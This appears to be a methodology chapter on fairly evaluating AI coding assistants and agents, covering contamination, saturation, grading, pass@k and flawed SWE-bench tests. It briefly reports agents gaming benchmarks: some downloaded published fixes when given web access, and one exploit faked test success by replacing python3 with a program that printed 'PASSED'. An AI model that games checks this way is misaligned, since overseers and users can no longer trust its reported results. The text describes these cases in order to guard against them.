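- **When errors appear.** A compiler rejects many faulty C and Java programs before they run, while Python and JavaScript programs fail later. In Nguyen and Nadi's experiment, 8 of the 33 C solutions did not compile and 3 more crashed. None of the JavaScript solutions could fail to compile, but 11 crashed. A comparison of compile errors alone would make C look much worse than JavaScript, although 11 solutions failed to run properly in each.
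- **Boilerplate.** A small Java program needs a class, a main method and often several imports before it does anything. Reading a list of numbers from text takes one line in Python and several in Java or C++. In *Multi-LCB*, a model can fail because of this extra code even if its algorithm is right.
- **Numbers and speed.** Whole numbers in Python can grow without limit, but a Java `int` overflows above about 2.1 billion. Tests with very large numbers therefore demand more care in Java. In contrast, a fixed time limit is harder on Python, which usually runs more slowly. Ivanova and colleagues allowed six seconds per test in every language.

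Random variation can also look like an effect of the language. One of Nguyen and Nadi's problems was to split a number into parts with the largest possible product. In Java and JavaScript, Copilot wrote a short loop that passed all 50 tests. In Python, it wrote 43 `if` statements, each for a single input, and passed 17. With only one sample per language, we can't know whether Copilot would have written the loop in Python on the next attempt.

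### Contamination

A task is contaminated if it, or its solution, was in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out, so its score overstates how well it will do on new tasks. Contamination that affects all assistants equally raises every score and hides differences between them. If it affects only one, it can reverse the ranking.

Experimenters rarely know what a model was trained on, and Nguyen and Nadi said they didn't know whether Copilot had trained on their LeetCode problems. Pinto, Steinmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Developer Experiences with a Contextualized AI Coding Assistant*, suspected contamination because Copilot had solved 42% of those problems in Python but only 28.7% of HumanEval, whose tasks were original. The higher score is more suspicious because the LeetCode problems were mostly medium or hard. But with only 33 problems,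 the 42% has a margin of error of about 16 points, so chance could account for the whole gap.

Problem release dates provide better evidence of contamination. *LiveCodeBench* records when each problem appeared, so experimenters can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cut-off. Ivanova and colleagues did this for their ten best models and found that scores were higher on older problems and fell in steps around the cut-off dates. A gradual increase in difficulty would not produce steps at those dates. The size of the effect also varied by language, presumably because people publish more solutions in some languages than in others. Contamination can therefore distort comparisons between languages as well as between models.

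Models probably memorise contest solutions much more easily than ordinary classes, because a contest problem has many published solutions to exactly the same question, while an ordinary class may exist in only one project. This may explain the apparent conflict with the real Python classes, where the older code gave the models no advantage.

To avoid testing assistants on code from their training data, researchers usually take only tasks that are newer than the models. Corso and colleagues accepted methods from 2023 because they believed that all four assistants dated from 2022, though Bard's model at the time, PaLM 2, came out in May 2023. Tabnine reproduced one developer's method exactly, which led the researchers to suspect that its training data contained very similar code.

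New tasks can also end up in the training data of later models. The classes from April 2025 were new to the models that Rahman and colleagues tested, but a model trained in 2026 may well have been trained on them. An assistant that can search the internet may also find a published solution that was not in its model's training data. For current products, the safest tasks are ones that the experimenters wrote themselves and have not published.

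### Saturation, and which tasks still work in 2026

A set of tasks is saturated when the assistants solve so many of them that the scores can no longer show which assistant is better. A small calculation shows how early this happens. Suppose two assistants each write one sample for each of the 164 HumanEval tasks. Only the tasks that one solves and the other fails can distinguish them. If the assistants are equally good, each of these tasks is like a coin toss, and the probability that all *n* favour the same assistant is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 6.3% for five tasks and 3.1% for six.

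At the usual 5% threshold, an assistant therefore has to win at least six tasks, even if it loses none. If one assistant solves 159 of the 164 tasks (97%), a rival with a perfect score would win only five, so the difference would not be statistically significant.

Tasks that are always solved or never solved don't help a comparison. Copilot solved 5 of Nguyen and Nadi's 33 problems in all four languages and 9 in none, so only the other 19 helped show which language it handled best.

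By autumn 2023, ChatGPT already made almost no mistakes on the original six textbook algorithms in Java. The algorithms are still useful for comparing the tests that assistants write, which were correct much less often. Ivanova and colleagues describe the older fixed benchmarks, including HumanEval, as largely saturated. Jain and colleagues also found in 2024 that some models seemed to have adapted to HumanEval and did less well on fresh problems.

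LeetCode and contest problems from early 2025 separated the 24 open-weight models, whose Python scores ranged from 17% to 74%. But the assistants of late 2026 run on stronger models, and those problems are now old enough to be in the training data. LeetCode is still useful for new problems, especially hard ones, and for testing languages other than Python, where the gaps between models were wider.

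In 2025, assistants had the most room to improve on code from real projects. Anyone who uses such code to compare current assistants should give them the whole project, since scores on isolated classes were low partly because the assistants lacked information.

Whatever the source of the tasks, a pilot run with the strongest assistant will show whether they are too easy. Experimenters can then replace the tasks that every assistant solves without changing which assistant leads, because those tasks give none of them an advantage. However, the percentages will fall and won't be comparable with scores from an unfiltered set.

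## Getting code from the assistants under equal conditions

Experimenters often cannot treat all assistants identically, because a chat page and an editor extension work so differently. Instead, they aim to let only the prompt and the product influence each code sample, and to record any help they give.

### Keeping samples apart

Beer and colleagues opened a new ChatGPT conversation for every sample because a second request in the same chat may return a variation on the first answer. Some products also remember earlier chats, so experimenters have to switch off that memory too.

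Copilot took more preparation because a finished program in the working folder would serve as a hint for the next one. Beer and colleagues created a new Java project or a new folder containing only a Python file, named the file after the algorithm, pasted in the prompt as a comment and placed the cursor inside an empty class. They then opened a panel that shows up to ten suggestions. Accepting a suggestion would have added it to the context for later suggestions, so they copied each one into a file elsewhere instead.

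A coding agent can leave files behind, change settings and search the internet, so it needs stricter isolation. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave every run its own container, a closed environment with its own files and a fixed share of the computer's power. The agent could reach the model but nothing else on the network.

Internet access can ruin an experiment by letting agents download the answers. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people reported in real software projects on GitHub. The projects have since fixed these problems, and the fixes are public. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. The block put one agent, OpenCode, at a disadvantage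 because it downloads its search tool the first time it needs it, so they installed the tool in advance.

### Repairs by hand

Beer and colleagues added Copilot's missing imports and deleted ChatGPT's surplus main functions, and these two repairs affect different scores. An extra main function rarely makes a program wrong, but it adds lines, and the code quality score depends on the number of lines. A missing import can stop the whole program from running, so adding it raises Copilot's correctness score, while ChatGPT gets no comparable help. The repair is reasonable because a developer's editor can add most imports with a click, but anyone who runs Copilot's output without a developer to fix it should expect a lower correctness score.

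Generated tests needed other repairs. The experimenters deleted ChatGPT's own version of the algorithm whenever it included one in a test suite. If a suite did not compile, or Python could not interpret it, two people corrected it together with as few changes as possible. They measured each repair by its Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. For example, adding the missing bracket to `self.assertEqual(fee(12), 8` is a distance of 1. They divided the distance by the length of the test code, excluding imports and comments, and got a modification rate of about 1% for both assistants.

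That figure measures how little the experimenters had to type, but not how many suites would have failed without their edits, because a single missing bracket can make a whole file unusable.

One kind of repair may also have raised the correctness scores. Beer and colleagues deleted unfinished assertions from some suites, since completing them would have meant supplying the expected results themselves. But a test that has lost its only assertion passes on any program that doesn't crash. A suite that could not run before the repair may therefore have been counted as correct afterward, even though it checks less than it should. Publishing scores from before and after the repairs would show how much difference they made.

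### The bias of regeneration

When a program failed to compile or Python could not interpret it, Beer and colleagues requested a new one instead of repairing it, until they had 50 usable samples per algorithm. Replacing failed programs in this way raises the score.

Suppose an assistant writes 100 programs. Twenty do not compile, and 64 of the other 80 are correct, so the true score is 64%. If the experimenter keeps replacing the programs that fail to compile until all 100 compile, the reported score will be about 80%, because 80% of the programs that compile are correct. In general, the reported score is the true score divided by the share of attempts that compile.

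Regeneration can also reverse a ranking. A second assistant whose programs always compile and are correct 70% of the time is better than the first but would appear 10 points worse.

The published results of the twelve-algorithm experiment omit the number of replacements, so readers cannot adjust the scores for them. In Java, ChatGPT produced 536 correct programs and Copilot produced 453. Even if Copilot never needed a replacement, ChatGPT would lose this lead only if more than 15% of its attempts had failed to compile.

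The comparison between languages is less reliable. Regeneration removes more of the faulty programs in Java than in Python because a Java compiler rejects mistakes such as a misspelled variable name before the program runs. Regeneration would account for ChatGPT's entire advantage in Java over Python if 11% of its Java attempts did not compile and none of its Python attempts needed replacing. For Copilot, the share of Java attempts that did not compile would have to be 17%.

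It is safer to keep every first attempt, count code that doesn't compile as incorrect, and report the compile rate separately. Some failures justify a new attempt, such as a crash of the experimenter's own server. Liu and Han excluded attempts lost to faults in their equipment, but they didn't allow a new attempt when an agent ran out of time, steps or space for its conversation.

### Why the same prompt returns different code

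A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, so the same prompt should return the same code each time.

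In practice, the code still varies. For *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sent each of 829 Python problems five times to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, and ran the five programs from each model on the same tests. The table shows the share of problems for which no test produced the same output from all five programs. These percentages are now out of date because the models are old.

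| Problems | Default (temperature 1) | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (165) | 75.8% | 43.6% |
| APPS (500) | 51.0% | 27.4% |
| HumanEval (164) | 47.6% | 18.3% |

For 40% of the HumanEval tasks, one of the five programs generated from the same request at the default setting passed every test and another passed none.

Ouyang and colleagues say the cause of the variation at temperature zero is disputed. One likely cause is that computers round decimal numbers, so the order of an addition can change the result. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A server that processes many users' requests together may not add the numbers in the same order every time. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

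Such differences can grow larger with agents, because they take many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve agent setups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same setup were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. Temperature zero did not make the scores steadier, and DeepSWE-preview solved only 20.4% of the tasks at that setting, compared with 31.4% at temperature 1. Setting the temperature to zero may therefore misrepresent a model's ability without making the results repeatable.

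Many products don't let the experimenter set the temperature. None of the three agents that Liu and Han tested sends a temperature to the model, so the provider's default applies. The experimenter has to accept the variation in the output and measure it with repeated samples.

Repeated samples should come from separate requests if possible, so Copilot's panel of ten suggestions is a slight concern. Ouyang and colleagues compared five programs from one request with five from separate requests on the CodeContests problems. At temperature 1, all five agreed on 9% of the test outputs in both cases. At temperature 0, programs from one request agreed on all the test outputs, compared with 37% for separate requests. Suggestions from one panel are therefore reasonable samples only if Copilot produced them with enough randomness, which Beer and colleagues could not control. Even at temperature 1,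 programs from a single request were almost identical on one measure of code structure, so comparing test outputs may miss some of their similarity.

### Products that change under the same name

Researchers can repeat an experiment with a product only while the product stays the same. In 2023, Copilot received continuous updates and users could not choose a version. Ortin (2026), who proposes a reporting standard in *SafeLLM4SE*, warns that even a service with a named model can change while the name and settings stay the same.

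InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three changes contributed to complaints about the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in spring 2026, while the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stayed the same. One change, on 4 March, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the screen seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. Another, on 16 April, added an instruction to be less wordy, which hurt coding quality, and Anthropic removed it four days later. An experimenter who tested Claude Code on 18 April and again on 22 April might have found an improvement and credited it to the model.

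Both the developer and the company may miss such a change. Anthropic says its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and that each change affected different users at different times. Two laboratories that tested "Claude Code with Opus 4.6" in the same week could therefore have been testing different products.

Updates are also frequent. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) counts 10 to 18 releases a week for the coding agents it examines, and most of these agents update themselves or prompt the user to update. Experimenters can turn off automatic updates and install the same version on every machine, but they can't control changes to a model on a company's servers. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the agent versions and model names but point out that the provider can change what runs behind a name at any time. Experimenters can avoid this problem by running an open-weight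 model on their own computer, although many developers use products that don't allow it.

For hosted products, collecting samples from all assistants over the same days and in alternating order helps separate differences between products from changes over time. Testing one assistant in March and the other in April would mix the two. If one assistant's scores suddenly change, researchers can use the sample dates to find when. Keeping every raw answer also lets other researchers regrade the code even when they can no longer generate it.

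### An agent is a model and a harness

The software around a model is often called a harness. It supplies the instructions and tools, and it controls which parts of a long conversation stay in the model's input. An experiment on two agents compares two combinations of model and harness, and the harness alone can greatly affect the results.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, ran one Qwen model on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with two versions of a harness. Both versions limited the model to a small working space of 20,480 tokens. One kept the whole conversation and stopped when the space was full. The other shortened old test logs and search results, and stepped in when the model kept repeating a failed command. The model solved 43 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. The gap almost disappeared when the model had about thirteen times as much space.

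Commercial agents normally have much more than 20,480 tokens, and differences between them are usually smaller. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that changing the harness changed the pass rate by at most 8 points, although it changed token use by up to 40-fold. Liu and Han tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and found that no harness was consistently best. Switching harness changed the outcome of about 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did running the same harness again.

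A few combinations of harness and model stood out. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses, apparently because it did not continue answers that reached the length limit. With one DeepSeek model, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. A harness's result with one model therefore may not hold with another model.

### Claude Code and Codex, alone and as reviewers

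Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, compared Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code with GPT-5.5 in Codex, as developers would use them. Both models now have successors. The 116 tasks were medium and hard Python problems from *LiveCodeBench*, all newer than the models' training data. Each product first solved the tasks alone, then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run the code, and had to return a complete final program.

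| Writer | Reviewer | Correct of 116 | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | None | 106 (91.4%) | | | $0.23 |
| Claude Code | Claude Code | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude Code | Codex | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |
| Codex | None | 83 (71.6%) | | | $0.19 |
| Codex | Codex | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| Codex | Claude Code | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |

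Review improved Codex's drafts but either did not improve Claude Code's or made them worse. The loss when Codex reviewed Claude Code's drafts was barely significant by McNemar's test, which counts the tasks where the results of two conditions differ. No pairing beat Claude Code alone, and having Claude Code review Codex's drafts cost almost twice as much as having it write the code itself.

The prompt may have caused some of the damage. It asked the reviewer to return the original program if it was correct, but the reviewer had to write out a full program either way, which made it easy to start over. In one case, Codex replaced a working solution with a different method that failed. Xiang and colleagues suggest first asking the reviewer whether the draft needs any changes.

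The experiment has some of the same weaknesses as the one on twelve algorithms. If an attempt ended in an error or a timeout, the experimenters tried again, up to four times. They kept only the tasks that had a usable program from all six conditions. This rule hides any difference in how often the two products fail to finish.

Formatting also affected at least one result. Claude Code "fixed" one of Codex's drafts merely by removing the marks that show where a block of code begins and ends, because the grading software could not read the program with them. One case hardly matters when Claude Code leads by 23 tasks, but more like it would make Codex look worse at programming than it is. Removing these marks from every answer before grading would prevent this.

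Claude Code and Codex may not have done equal work when each worked alone. The published prompts forbid reviewers to run code but don't forbid the assistants writing it to do so. Claude Code took 86 seconds per task on its own and Codex took 39, and Xiang and colleagues suspect that Claude checked its first draft more thoroughly. The 20-point gap fairly compares the two products at the "high" effort setting, but that setting may not lead to the same amount of checking in both.

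### When a developer operates the assistant

In all these experiments, nobody reads the code and asks the assistant to correct it before it is graded. Developers often do this, so some researchers give people the assistant and grade the code they hand in.

About two years after Copilot's public launch, GitHub ran such a trial of its own product. It recruited 243 developers with at least five years of Python experience and randomly assigned them to work with Copilot or without AI. They wrote part of a web server for restaurant reviews, and GitHub ran ten unit tests on each submission. Of the 202 valid submissions, 104 came from the Copilot group and 98 from the group without AI. Developers with Copilot were 53.2% more likely to pass all ten tests. This is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 40% to 61% or from 10% to 15%.

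Developers then reviewed the code without knowing who had used Copilot. They found one readability problem per 18.2 lines with Copilot and one per 16.0 lines without it. Random assignment and blind review protect well against bias, but GitHub sells Copilot and also chose the task, the measures and what to publish. The post is also unclear about how many developers passed all ten tests. It describes the reviewers as the 25 developers whose code had passed. If only 25 of the 202 had passed, a 53.2% difference could easily be due to chance, yet GitHub reports it as highly significant. Presumably more developers passed and only some of them became reviewers.

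*More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, 2026), a university-led experiment, measured what developers finished and whether they understood it. It analysed the work of 69 students, researchers and professional developers. Each person did one task with AI and a different one without, in random order, with up to 75 minutes for each. Because everyone worked under both conditions, differences in skill between people largely cancel out.

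Martin-Lopez and colleagues scored each program from 0 to 100 according to how many of the required features worked. The median was 84 with AI and 35 without. Participants then answered questions about the code they had just submitted, which they could consult. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without. After adjusting for the task and the participant's background, the researchers estimate that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 points. They call this a loss of "code ownership", though the questions tested only short-term understanding. Participants also seemed to finish faster with AI, but the effect disappeared when the researchers analyzed only the first session.

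The contrast was sharpest when master's students wrote a test suite. The median suite was complete with AI and scored 42.5 without it. But the students who had used AI answered 67% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the others. Only about a dozen students did this task, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Participants who drop out or break the rules create a problem similar to regeneration. Martin-Lopez and colleagues excluded 21 of their 90 participants, eight of them because they had written too little code to ask questions about. If those eight got stuck in the session without AI, excluding them makes AI's benefit look smaller than it was.

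Trials like these can show whether an assistant helps a person complete a task, and whether that person can still explain the result. Unattended runs can't show either, because a developer may catch an assistant's mistakes or trust its code too readily. But both trials compared AI with no AI, so they don't show which assistant is better. Martin-Lopez and colleagues let participants use any AI tool and did not record which ones they chose. To rank two assistants with such a trial, an experimenter would have to assign each developer one of them and recruit enough people to average out differences in skill.

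## Grading generated code as correct

Most of these experiments count a program as correct if it passes all the reference tests. Running tests is fast and applies the same standard to every assistant, but the results are only as reliable as the tests. Experimenters can also calculate several scores from the same test results, and these scores do not always rank the assistants in the same order.

### From sample to verdict

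The parcel task (5 euros, or 8 euros above 10 kilograms) is enough to show the procedure.

1. The experimenter fixes the names in the prompt: a function `fee` that takes a weight in kilograms and returns the price as a number. Otherwise an assistant might write a good function called `shipping_cost`, and every test would fail because `fee` does not exist.
2. The experimenter tries out the tests. The reference implementation has to pass all of them, and an empty function has to fail.
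3. A script puts the sample in a clean folder with the tests and compiles it. For Python, the script imports the file instead, which reveals syntax errors but not a misspelled variable inside a function.
4. The script runs every test with a time limit, because a faulty loop might never end.
5. The script records whether each test passed, failed an assertion, crashed or ran out of time.

The result of every test is worth keeping, not just the final verdict. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 33 studies and benchmarks in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* and warn that skipped tests or misread output can otherwise be mistaken for success. They also describe an early experiment on repairing the programming language PHP, in which the repaired version of PHP helped judge its own tests.

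Agents make this kind of problem more likely because they can change the computer they work on. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) showed in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a script could get full marks without editing any source code, by replacing the `python3` program with one that printed "PASSED". They now copy only the agent's code changes into a fresh container and run the tests there.

### Partial credit

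Code is valid if it runs without errors, partly correct if it passes some of the reference tests, and fully correct if it passes all of them. Yetiştiren and colleagues used these categories for their HumanEval samples from January 2023:

| 164 tasks | ChatGPT | Copilot | CodeWhisperer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid code | 153 | 150 | 148 |
| Passed all tests | 107 | 76 | 51 |
| Passed some tests | 37 | 38 | 66 |
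| Passed no tests, or invalid | 20 | 50 | 47 |
| Average share of tests passed | 78.1% | 59.9% | 52.0% |

ChatGPT did best on every measure, but whether Copilot or CodeWhisperer came second depended on the measure. Copilot solved 25 more tasks than CodeWhisperer, a lead of 15 percentage points, but it led by only 8 points in the average share of tests passed. CodeWhisperer passed at least one test on 117 tasks, slightly more than Copilot's 114.

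All-or-nothing scoring and the average share can also put two assistants in opposite orders. Suppose each assistant attempts four tasks with ten tests each:

| Tests passed | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Fully correct | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| Assistant B | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 25% | 85% |

A developer who wants to use the code unchanged should prefer A. B might be better for someone who expects to finish the work by hand, which is why Yetiştiren and colleagues argue for counting partly correct code as a partial success.

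However, the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how much work remains. Suppose the parcel task has tests for 3, 5, 8, 10 and 12 kilograms. A function with `>=` instead of `>` fails only the test for 10 kilograms and scores 80%. A function that ignores the weight and always returns 5 also scores 80%, because four of the five parcels cost 5 euros. Adding more tests with light parcels would raise both scores without improving either function.

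Partial credit is more useful when hardly any sample is perfect. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, gives an agent a program that it can run but not read, such as the database SQLite, and asks for a new version that behaves the same way. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that the benchmark records the share of tests passed but counts a task as solved only if all of them pass. Reporting the share as well as the number of solved tasks lets readers tell a nearly complete program from a useless one.

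### Several attempts: pass@k

Because assistants return different code each time, one sample per task can be lucky or unlucky. The measure pass@k estimates the probability that at least one of *k* samples is correct. For each task, the experimenter collects *n* samples (at least *k*), counts the *c* correct ones and calculates

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of selections of *k* samples that contain only incorrect ones, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one correct sample. The experiment's score is the average of this value over all tasks.

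Suppose 3 of 10 samples are correct. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. Of the 45 possible pairs of samples, 21 contain only incorrect ones, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45 = 0.533. Pass@8 is 1 because only seven samples are incorrect.

A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ with the measured success rate as p, gives 0.51 for two samples. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced HumanEval, shows that this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. If an assistant solves a task half of the time, its true pass@2 is 0.75. An experimenter who collects two samples will find none, one or two correct with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, which averages 0.625. The full formula gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages 0.75.

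The formula also allows comparisons between experiments with different numbers of samples. *PythonSaga* (2024) reports that the developers of the code model StarCoder used 200 samples per task for open-source models and 20 for models they accessed through a company's interface. The scores based on 20 samples are less precise but not systematically higher or lower.

Pass@1, the average share of correct samples, is the right measure for a user who takes the first answer. ChatGPT's 89.3% in Java in Beer and colleagues' experiment is a pass@1 score, apart from the effect of replacing programs that did not compile. A higher *k* suits a user who requests several answers and can tell which one is right, for instance by running a good set of tests.

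Two assistants can have the same pass@1 but very different pass@*k* scores at higher *k*. For example, two assistants might each generate ten samples for each of ten tasks. One gets three samples right on every task, while the other gets all ten right on three tasks and none right on the other seven. Both have a pass@1 of 0.30, but pass@5 is 0.92 for the first and 0.30 for the second.

A high *k* can also hide a large difference between models. In a hypothetical example by Ortin, two models have similar pass@5 scores of 0.86 and 0.90, but their average success rates are 0.33 and 0.53, a difference that a developer who uses only the first answer would quickly notice.

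### False passes and false failures

A false pass is an incorrect program that passes the reference tests. If the parcel task had tests only for 3 and 12 kilograms, the function with `>=` would be a false pass. A false failure is a correct program that fails the tests, for example because a test requires the text "8 euros" when the prompt asked only for the price.

To find false passes, Corso and colleagues inspected the generated Java methods that had passed the projects' own tests:

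| | Copilot | ChatGPT | Bard | Tabnine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the developers' tests | 47 | 34 | 23 | 20 | 124 |
| Also judged correct by inspection | 32 | 23 | 15 | 13 | 83 |

A third of the methods that passed the tests failed the inspection, even though the tests had high coverage. The share was similar for all four assistants, between 32% and 35%, so using the tests alone would have produced the same ranking but higher scores.

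Inspection is also fallible. The two inspectors initially disagreed on 19 of the 124 methods. In one published example, Copilot's method passed every test but crashed when given null instead of a list. Corso and colleagues counted it as incorrect because the original method handled null, but the comment describing the task did not mention that case. A developer who read only the comment could reasonably have written the same code.

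*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which adds tests to catch incorrect code that passes the original tests. A language model writes some of the new inputs, and the software creates others by altering existing ones. The reference implementation supplies the expected results. EvalPlus expanded HumanEval's tests 81-fold, according to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023). Another survey, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023), reports that the new tests lowered pass@k by up to 15% in an evaluation of 14 models, including GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

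The expanded tests also put two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, ahead of ChatGPT, although neither had beaten it on the original tests. These models are now obsolete, but the result shows that weak tests can bias comparisons between models.

Most of the added tests were unnecessary. A reduced version of the expanded set was 47 times smaller and found errors about as well. It was less than twice the size of the original set, so choosing the right inputs matters much more than having many.

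### Weak tests in SWE-bench

Each SWE-bench task is a real software problem that developers fixed with a pull request, a proposed code change that a project's maintainers review before merging. An agent receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and returns a patch, a set of changes to that code.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the benchmark grades each patch with two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and must pass after the change. The second group contains regression tests, which passed before the change and must still pass, to check that the patch didn't break anything else. The project's developers wrote many of these tests to check their own fix, so the tests may miss errors in a different fix or fail one that is correct.

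The evidence that incorrect code can pass benchmark tests is strong. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench Verified and corrected the program that reads the test results. It found 169 incorrect patches that had passed, and its corrections changed 24.4% of the leaderboard's ranks. Amazon's coding agent had led with 55% against 54.2% for the agent devlo, but both scored 53.6% after the corrections.

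In the later *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched much harder for errors. They first generated tests for code that the existing tests did not reach. They then had a language model write patches that were wrong but still passed, and added tests to catch those. The new tests rejected 2,184, or about 20%, of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

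Some of the rejected patches may have been acceptable. In one task, agents had to change how the web framework Django passes a password to a database program. The developers' fix converted the password to text. 25 of the agents' patches did not, and they failed a new test that used a numeric password. Yu and colleagues call those patches wrong, but their summary of the request does not mention numeric passwords. They tried to remove tests that merely matched the developers' fix, and they asked three language models to judge which alternative patches were equivalent. These checks reduce the risk of rejecting correct patches but cannot eliminate it, so the true share of false passes could be below 20%.

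Experimenters can catch some false passes without writing new tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that running only the test files the developers had changed inflated the scores, and recommends running all tests that check the program's behaviour. It also traced 36.4% of the patches it judged certainly incorrect to faulty changes beyond those in the developers' fix, so patches that do more than necessary are worth reviewing more closely.

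### Over-strict tests

OpenAI's engineers examined 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, all of which its o3 model had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. This percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI did not choose the tasks at random. But even if every other task were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

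In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so any solution without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description had left out. For example, one pull request had fixed three problems in a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

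A model can also pass over-strict tests because the answer was in its training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) searched the whole benchmark for such tests. They had two language models read each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models predicted that a reasonable correct solution could fail. This method flagged 89% of the tasks known to be over-strict and only 4% of those known to be sound. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark. In one flagged task, Django crashed when a user entered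 an extremely large date. The test required the result to be the exact text "0-0-0", which the description did not mention.

The top 30 agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 88% of the others. Harder tasks might have stricter tests by coincidence, so Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests. When they regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, 61% passed.

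If every patch that passed the looser tests on flagged tasks were correct, each agent would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 of the 30 agents would change rank. Those gains are upper limits, because looser tests also let more incorrect patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests in tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed then passed.

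Yu and colleagues' stricter tests lowered the scores by an average of 14.6 points, while these looser ones raised them by up to 12. The two corrections cannot simply be added, because they partly reflect different views of what a task requires. For example, one reviewer might expect the code to handle a numeric password, while another might consider that an unstated requirement. Even so, a lead of one or two points on the original tests is too small to show which agent writes correct code more often.

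### Repairing a benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing SWE-bench Pro and estimating that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken. An automated review supervised by researchers found 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers found 249.

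Dan and colleagues then repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed another 89, which together make up 66% of the tasks. In 223 cases, the only change specific to the task was to its grading files, often just to stop the software from running unrelated tests, so 66% is not the share of tasks that had been giving wrong verdicts. Apart from grading and setup faults, the most common problem was tests that required something the description did not state, which affected 141 tasks. To check a repaired description, an engineer who had not seen the original task wrote a solution from the text alone, and the repair counted only if that solution passed the tests.

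These reviewers found few tasks with weak tests. Dan and colleagues list 34 tasks (5%) with insufficient tests, and OpenAI's two reviews found 4% and 9%. Yet Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for about half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and reported a similar rate for a sample from SWE-bench Pro. People who read a test suite probably notice when it leaves out a whole feature but overlook many unusual inputs. Some of the generated tests may also check for behavior that the task doesn't require.

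On the 642 tasks that remained, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 99.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%, a difference of two tasks. Opus 5 was one of the two models whose failed attempts helped the team find tasks to repair or remove, so the revised benchmark may slightly favor it. With so small a gap, that could determine which model ranks first.

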